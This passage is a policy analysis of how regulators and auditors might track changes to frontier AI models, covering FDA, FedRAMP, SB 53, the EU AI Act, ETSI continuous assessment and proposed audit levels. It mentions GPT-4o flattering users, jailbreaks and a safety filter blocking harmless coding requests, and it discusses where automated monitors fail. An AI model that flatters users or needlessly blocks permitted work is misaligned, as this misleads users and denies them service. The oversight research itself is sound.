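According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the device maker, not the model's developer, would have to evaluate the finished product. After a change, the maker might repeat the tests the device passed before going on sale, possibly under a predetermined plan. This works if the maker knows about the change. Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash in October 2026 without notifying customers, and FDA is asking how makers could detect such updates.

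*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) proposes running a standard test every night and looking for a change in the results. Its author, a consultant, had suggested this to FDA in October 2024. The approach resembles the low-cost tracking methods of Chauvin and colleagues, but it measures performance on the device's actual task, so an alarm is better evidence of whether patients are affected.

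FDA also suggests that model developers could confidentially file information about their models that device makers could refer to, including commitments to announce updates. Filing would be voluntary, and FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A hospital supplier that pays for a small share of a model's traffic can do little to increase that incentive.

Developers increasingly use language models to grade another model's answers and choose which update to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA has not said what evidence an update chosen this way needs. It proposes that the maker document an independent clinical evaluation of the change under the plan's protocol. The concern also applies to sycophancy scores, which OpenAI used both as a test and as a reward in training.

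### FedRAMP's yearly assessment and its notices of change

FedRAMP resembles the ISO cycle more closely. On its established route, Rev5, an independent assessor tests a selection of a cloud service's security controls each year. Between assessments, the provider has had to send monthly evidence, such as vulnerability scans and a list of unfixed weaknesses. FedRAMP is moving to shared reports every three months instead. A newer route, 20x, relies more on automated checks.

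Providers also used to give 30 days' notice before any significant change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP began drafting a lighter system in 2025 and published the resulting rules, *Significant Change Notification* (2026), on 24 June 2026. The rules define a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy, and they require the provider to classify each one.

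| Class | Example | Notice to agencies and others concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, tuning performance settings | None |
| Adaptive | Large but incremental improvements, adding models to an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving data centres, adding an AI capability that uses government data in a new way | Initial plans 30 business days before starting and final plans 10 before; then within 5 after finishing and within 5 after verification |
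| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security class | New assessment needed |

In late 2026, these rules are compulsory only for providers seeking a new 20x certification. Other providers may adopt them early and must follow them from 1 January 2027, although existing Rev5 providers have a grace period until 1 June and existing 20x providers have until their first independent assessment begun after 1 January. FedRAMP said in a February post, *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), that it hoped most Rev5 providers would switch by the end of 2026.

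The provider classifies each change itself and usually needs no permission, even for a transformative change. If a change raises security questions that need human judgement, the provider should bring in an outside assessor beforehand. In an emergency it may act first and send the notices afterwards. It must keep a record of how it classified each potential significant change, and each notice must include the reason for the change, an analysis of its impact and the approver's name. FedRAMP can inspect the records and may require a provider under a corrective action plan to seek approval in advance.

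### Why a new model can count as a modest change

FedRAMP classifies AI changes mainly by what happens to government data. If a provider adds a far more capable model to an AI service the government has already approved, without sending data anywhere new, it must tell its customers within ten business days of finishing the change. If it adds a simple summarising tool from a new supplier that will handle government data, it may have to give six weeks' notice. This makes sense for a programme that protects data, but it would be a poor way to rank the risks of frontier models, because a model can become better at helping with cyberattacks, or more likely to flatter users, while every security control stays the same.

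The next table applies the classes to some of the earlier cases, supposing that each service had been in FedRAMP under the current rules.

| Change | Likely class | When agencies would have heard |
|---|---|---|
| A new Claude model on an approved service | Adaptive | Up to 10 business days after launch |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Adaptive, if significant at all | By 9 May, ten days after the rollback ended |
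| Anthropic's load-balancing change, August 2025 | Routine recurring | Never, under these rules |
| The Grok prompt edit, May 2025 | None, because the employee bypassed review | Only after xAI found it |

In the first row, the rules improve on a yearly audit. Agencies would hear about each new model within about two weeks and receive the provider's own analysis of its impact, whereas the file on a Claude model waits about six months on average for the next surveillance audit. The rules would help less in the other rows, because the notice about GPT-4o would have arrived after the damage was over, and the load-balancing change is almost exactly the kind of routine tuning that FedRAMP exempts.

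Putting new models in the transformative class would create difficulties. Thirty business days is about six weeks, and Anthropic's launches in 2026 came a median of three weeks apart, so customers would often be reading plans for two or three models at once. Advance notice could delay an urgent safety fix, though FedRAMP's emergency exception would probably prevent that. A provider would also still have to classify each change before it knew all the effects, as OpenAI would have had to with GPT-4o.

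FedRAMP's format would still be worth copying. It gives providers a short series of questions and concrete examples for each class, which makes a bad classification easier to challenge than if the rules relied on the word "significant" alone. A certification body could write a similar scheme into its contracts with frontier developers, using measured changes in behaviour and ability in place of security controls. It would then hear about most registered changes within weeks, but it would need staff to read the notices, and a surveillance audit of a few days leaves no obvious time for that.

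### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of any outside evaluators.

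The report's timing is much better than that of a yearly visit, and anyone can read it. But the law does not define "substantially modified", so the developer again judges first whether a change qualifies, and the state does not approve the report before launch. The risk summaries also concern catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a developer could report on those fully without mentioning that a model had become sycophantic.

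The EU AI Act comes closer to FDA's approach. A high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. FDA reviews manufacturers' plans for changes, but the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, do their own assessments without an outside reviewer.

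The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment tools, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The modification rule would not by itself require a new assessment of a general-purpose model like Claude or GPT. Developers of those models have had separate duties since August 2025, including keeping their technical documentation up to date. A company that built a recruitment tool on gemini-3.7-flash would have had to decide whether Google's redirect was a substantial modification of the tool while the new model was already handling the tool's requests.

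## Proposals to match frontier AI audits to the rate of change

The US rules for medical devices and cloud services require a review or a notice when a product changes, but regulators wrote them for narrower products than frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes outside audits designed for frontier developers, in which an auditor checks each claim roughly as often as its subject changes.

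In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that argues for outside audits of frontier models (Fortune, 2026). The paper came out the same month. Its many co-authors work at universities, research institutes and evaluation companies, and do not necessarily agree with all of it.

These audits would have a wider scope than ISO/IEC 42001 certification audits, which cover only the management system. The auditor would test models and their serving configurations, read confidential records and examine how the company makes decisions about safety.

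### Three speeds of checking

Brundage and colleagues are particularly concerned about "configuration drift", which is close to what Facchini calls version drift. A developer can cause it by giving the model a new tool, relaxing a filter, replacing a safety classifier or routing some users' requests differently. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Facchini's results for GPT-4.1 suggest that this concern is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to what it examines.

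| What the auditor checks | When | A question from the earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, release procedures, incident response, security | Yearly or half-yearly | Can one xAI employee change Grok's prompt alone? |
| Training runs, releases, later training of a model, incidents | At each event | Did OpenAI have good reason to overrule its testers on GPT-4o? |
| Live behaviour, configuration, patterns of use | Continuously, with software | Is Anthropic sending Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers? |

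An auditor would check more often where change is faster, the risk is greater or the evidence is weaker. A lead auditor would combine the findings.

Some subjects need both a yearly audit and more frequent checks. A yearly auditor can establish who is allowed to edit Grok's prompt, but only continuous monitoring could have caught the old instructions that became active again for sixteen hours in July 2025. A release procedure likewise needs a yearly review of its design and a check at each launch that staff followed it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the surveillance auditor does both in one visit, using a sample of files. The certification body is already allowed to audit at short notice after a change, but it is not required to.

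### Why a yearly check suits governance

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) make a similar division for a developer's internal audits in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They judge that assurance about a model becomes outdated quickly, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer keeps changing it. In their view, assurance about the surrounding systems, such as logging and access controls, lasts longer, and assurance about governance lasts longest, because companies rarely change who can approve or stop a release.

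The strongest defence of the yearly cycle is that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system, which belongs mostly in the slow category. If an auditor establishes in January that a developer requires a risk assessment before every launch, that rule may well survive a dozen launches, and monthly audits would mostly confirm that it was still in place. On this view, critics are blaming the yearly audit for not doing the job of model testing.

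The defence has limits. Gomez and colleagues rate the decay as high, medium or low without measuring it, and governance at frontier developers may change faster than they expect. They note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that new departments can deviate from established procedures. Governance can also look sound while the controls beneath it fail. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers exploited known software vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched.

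Gomez and colleagues therefore keep the yearly audit as a baseline and consider three faster options:

- Quarterly or half-yearly audits suit the riskiest areas, especially after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. They are rare even in other high-risk industries, because each audit can take several weeks and occupies the people under review as well as the auditors.
- An event-driven review could follow a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) or a release without the required sign-off. It gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks. At Anthropic's median pace in 2026, the company would launch at least two more models in that time.
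- Continuous auditing uses software to gather and assess evidence as it appears. It interrupts staff less, but it is expensive to build and best suited to technical controls.

They also separate how often auditors visit an area from how often they reconsider which areas to visit. Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess the risks behind their plan at least yearly, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan written that summer would have given too little attention to the risk of such attacks. A certification body could reconsider its plan every quarter without adding visits, so this is one of the cheaper improvements.

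### What a certificate with conditions would say

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate stays in force until it expires or the certification body acts against it. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model, and defines what counts as a material change. After a material change, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until a review is complete. The developer is expected to warn the auditor of changes in advance. A related aviation rule requires an organisation to seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

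Suppose an auditor had issued a certificate like this for Claude Fable 5 at its launch on 9 June 2026. The conditions and limits below are invented, but Anthropic did add a new safety classifier before the model returned on 1 July.

| Condition | Did the new filter break it? |
|---|---|
| The weights match the version the auditor tested | No, since Anthropic described no retraining |
| The safety filters and their settings are the ones the auditor tested | Yes |
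| The filters block no more than 2% of a fixed set of harmless coding requests | Possibly, because the new filter blocks more of them |
| Known jailbreaks succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts | Probably not, but the auditor would have to repeat the test |
| Customers reach the model only by routes the auditor examined | No |
| No report of a serious jailbreak remains unresolved | No, and the filter helped to resolve one |
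| The release procedure is the one the auditor reviewed | No |

The filter clearly breaks only the second condition, but that is enough to flag the certificate, even though Anthropic added the filter to make the model safer. If a flag looked like a failure, a developer would have a reason to delay a better safeguard until the auditor was free. The flag should therefore mean only that no outsider has checked the new configuration yet. The auditor and Anthropic could also agree beforehand on a short test for new filters, much as the FDA approves a device maker's tests in advance, so that the flag can be cleared within days.

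The second condition could name an exact version of the filter, which software can check easily, but any small edit would then violate it. If it required only that the filters perform as well as before, it would be violated less often, but checking it would require the right test. A sensible certificate would probably use both, so that a version change triggers a quick retest and a failed retest triggers a downgrade.

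The sixth condition might have flagged the certificate earlier, when Amazon's report of a jailbreak reached the government. Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to apply to new information about an unchanged model, but a certificate can list such information as a trigger as easily as it can list a new filter. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have needed to lapse at any stage, because it covers the management system rather than Fable 5.

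### ETSI's method for continuous assessment

ETSI, one of three organisations that the European Union officially recognises as setting European standards, has already worked out much of the procedure for such a certificate. Its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes a method for checking an AI system throughout its life. The method is meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, which does not itself require continuous auditing. ETSI (2026) said in its announcement that audits at a single point in time were no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing.

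The method has four steps:

1. The developer collects the requirements that apply to the system, from laws, standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and its own policies.
2. It turns each requirement into something software can measure, with a threshold and a frequency.
3. Software gathers evidence such as logs, test results and samples of output, and compares it with the thresholds.
4. If the results miss a threshold, whoever is responsible for the assessment withdraws or lowers the system's conformity status, and the developer has to correct the problem.

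A new assessment can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to problems such as declining performance. The developer must also run one whenever it deploys a new model. If it followed this rule, no registered release would go six months without a check, although the check would be automated and narrower than an auditor's visit.

ETSI illustrates the method with two invented companies. One sells an assistant that summarises customer support messages and might reveal personal data. Software scans its output every week and at every deployment. The assistant passes because personal data appears in 0.3% of outputs and log entries, below the limit of 0.5%. The other company predicts demand for a retailer and checks daily whether current sales data still resemble the data its model learned from. The drift score is 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, so the system is temporarily non-conformant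 and the company has eight days to retrain it. These examples explain the method but are not evidence that it works on a frontier model, whose behaviour is much harder to reduce to a few numbers.

A developer can use the method to assess itself or give the results to an outside assessor. ETSI also describes a "living certificate". The certification body's own systems would read the evidence continuously and could renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The developer would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly.

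Companies that build on other companies' models could also benefit, because ETSI allows one system's assessment to look up the current status of a component from another supplier. An investment fund using gemini-3.7-flash could in principle have learned of Google's redirect in October 2026 this way, without anyone reading a changelog. Google would first have to offer such lookups and treat the redirect as a change of status.

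ETSI describes its method as assessing AI systems, whereas management system standards cover the processes around them. The two could be combined, with software measuring the system daily and an auditor checking once a year whether the developer chose sensible measurements and acted on the results.

### How far auditors have got

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

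| Level | Duration | Monitoring | Changes the auditor could detect | Rough cost | Expected to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | None after the audit | None after the audit | $300,000–600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| 2 | Months at least | Limited, to confirm that the audited system is the one in use | Some configuration drift | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
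| 3 | Several years | Continuous and automated | Drift in behaviour, large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs, and copies without safeguards | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They call the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates depended on large investments starting soon. Automatic downgrading of certificates appears only at level 3, so by their timetable nobody could have issued such a certificate in 2026. A simpler version, in which the developer reports its changes and the auditor decides what to do, would need much less technology.

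Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first Level 1 audits. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, worked from Anthropic's documents, written answers and interviews.

There is little evidence that level 2 arrived by mid-2026. Level 2 needed standard methods and better ways to protect companies' secrets, and the clearest progress has been in protecting secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that AVERI reported in August 2026. The test took place inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment on Google's side. The hardware let both parties confirm which code would run before AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted weights went in. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute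 ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

Both the questions and the weights stayed confidential, which was an achievement because earlier trials of enclaves had used only small models that were not in commercial service. But AVERI tested only one lightweight model on one set of safety questions. A level 2 audit would take months and include staff interviews, incident records and checks that the tested system is the one customers use. Early 2027 looks optimistic for continuous monitoring of a whole company, because a single confidential test was still new in August.

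Developers have meanwhile moved towards outside checks. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. This event-driven check would come before the release instead of six months later. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now embed and pay outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors as a low-tech form of continuous monitoring, which US regulators already use at large banks and nuclear power plants. Evaluators paid by the developer are less independent than a regulator's inspectors, but they could learn about a change on the day it happens.

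Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* on 6 December 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors' ability to examine changes when they happen will matter more than whether the companies meet the hiring deadline.

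### Objections and replies

Nobody has agreed how large a change must be before an AI system should be audited again. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors have no equivalent. ETSI requires a fresh review of the assessment method after "significant changes" to the system, its data or the requirements, but, like ISO/IEC 42001, it does not define "significant". The size of an edit is a poor guide, since a few lines of instructions were enough to transform Grok's behavior.

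A partial solution is to set limits on a change's effects. A developer and an auditor can agree on a limit for leaked personal data without agreeing on what makes a change significant. Someone still has to choose the limit, and in ETSI's example the company's engineers chose 0.5%, partly because detection tools raise false alarms. An assistant that wrote 100,000 summaries a day could expose personal data in 500 of them and still pass. Still, challenging a written figure is easier for an auditor than arguing about whether a change was significant.

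Continuous checks could also produce so many alarms that people stop reading them. If software runs 20 checks a day on a model and each check fails by mistake once in a thousand runs, the developer gets about seven false alarms a year, or more than one a week with ten models in service. The developer could wait for several failures in a row, as the company in ETSI's drift example did when it recorded its problem after three consecutive days above the limit. However, a three-day rule would have missed Grok's sixteen-hour incident. The rule for raising an alarm therefore has to depend on the harm. A check for hate speech or missing safeguards should raise an alarm at the first failure, even if it is sometimes wrong, while a gradual decline in coding quality can wait for confirmation.

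A frontier developer can afford a level 1 audit of every release. At the estimated prices, auditing each of the 12 models that Anthropic released between mid-January and early November 2026 would have cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million in total, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a year of continuous auditing to cost. Time is a bigger constraint than money. A three-week audit of every release would have kept a team busy for most of the year, and some launches were only days apart. Safety staff would also have to take time away from safety work to answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues take this burden seriously, and it is a good reason to let software collect routine evidence and to reserve interviews for the most important changes.

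Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than paying them. Few people know enough about frontier models, and many of those who do own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, letting specialists work under a lead auditor and creating an accreditation programme. These plans are sensible but take time, and several companies are now trying to hire auditors in the same month. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even experienced auditors would have to keep learning.

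A small market also makes independence difficult. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An audit firm with a $3 million contract would need at least $20 million in total fees to stay within the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that do not depend on the company being audited. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic were still paying their own evaluators. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, so the problem is a reason to change who pays rather than to keep the yearly cycle.

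Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, and the AVERI test shows that an auditor can question a model without seeing its weights. An enclave does less to protect interviews, incident reports and records of disputed decisions, so auditors would still need confidentiality agreements or supervised access for those. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. That is stricter than ISO/IEC 42006, which lets a certification body proceed if it judges that it can do without the material.

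Secrecy about the results is a more serious problem for a live certificate, because a downgrade does little for customers who never hear about it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* relays a Reuters report from October 2026 that both companies sought a say over what outside evaluators could publish. OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information, and Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A workable compromise would let the developer remove technical secrets from a report but give it no say over the certificate's published status. Certification bodies already handle ISO/IEC 42001 audit reports and certificate status in much the same way.

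The hardest objection to answer is that automated checks detect only what they were built to measure. Even for certification, ETSI has the developer choose the metrics, although the outside auditor may have to accept them. The method would therefore probably have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, as would a change plan written by OpenAI, and the certificate would have stayed valid throughout that weekend.

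Brundage and colleagues say that researchers may be able to detect changed weights from outside, but have hardly studied whether they can reliably detect a changed system prompt or safety filter. Developers can change these parts of a model's configuration fastest. An auditor with access to the developer's deployment records could see such changes directly, if the records were complete. The monitoring software also needs checking, and Gomez and colleagues cite a warning that this can become an infinite regress, in which each audit tool needs another to oversee it.

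People have to look for the failures that automated checks miss. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and to keep exploring models without a fixed script, because testers find unexpected failures this way. A yearly auditor can also compare the list of automated checks with the risks that staff already discuss. At OpenAI in early 2025, that comparison could have shown that staff discussed sycophancy but had no automated check for it.
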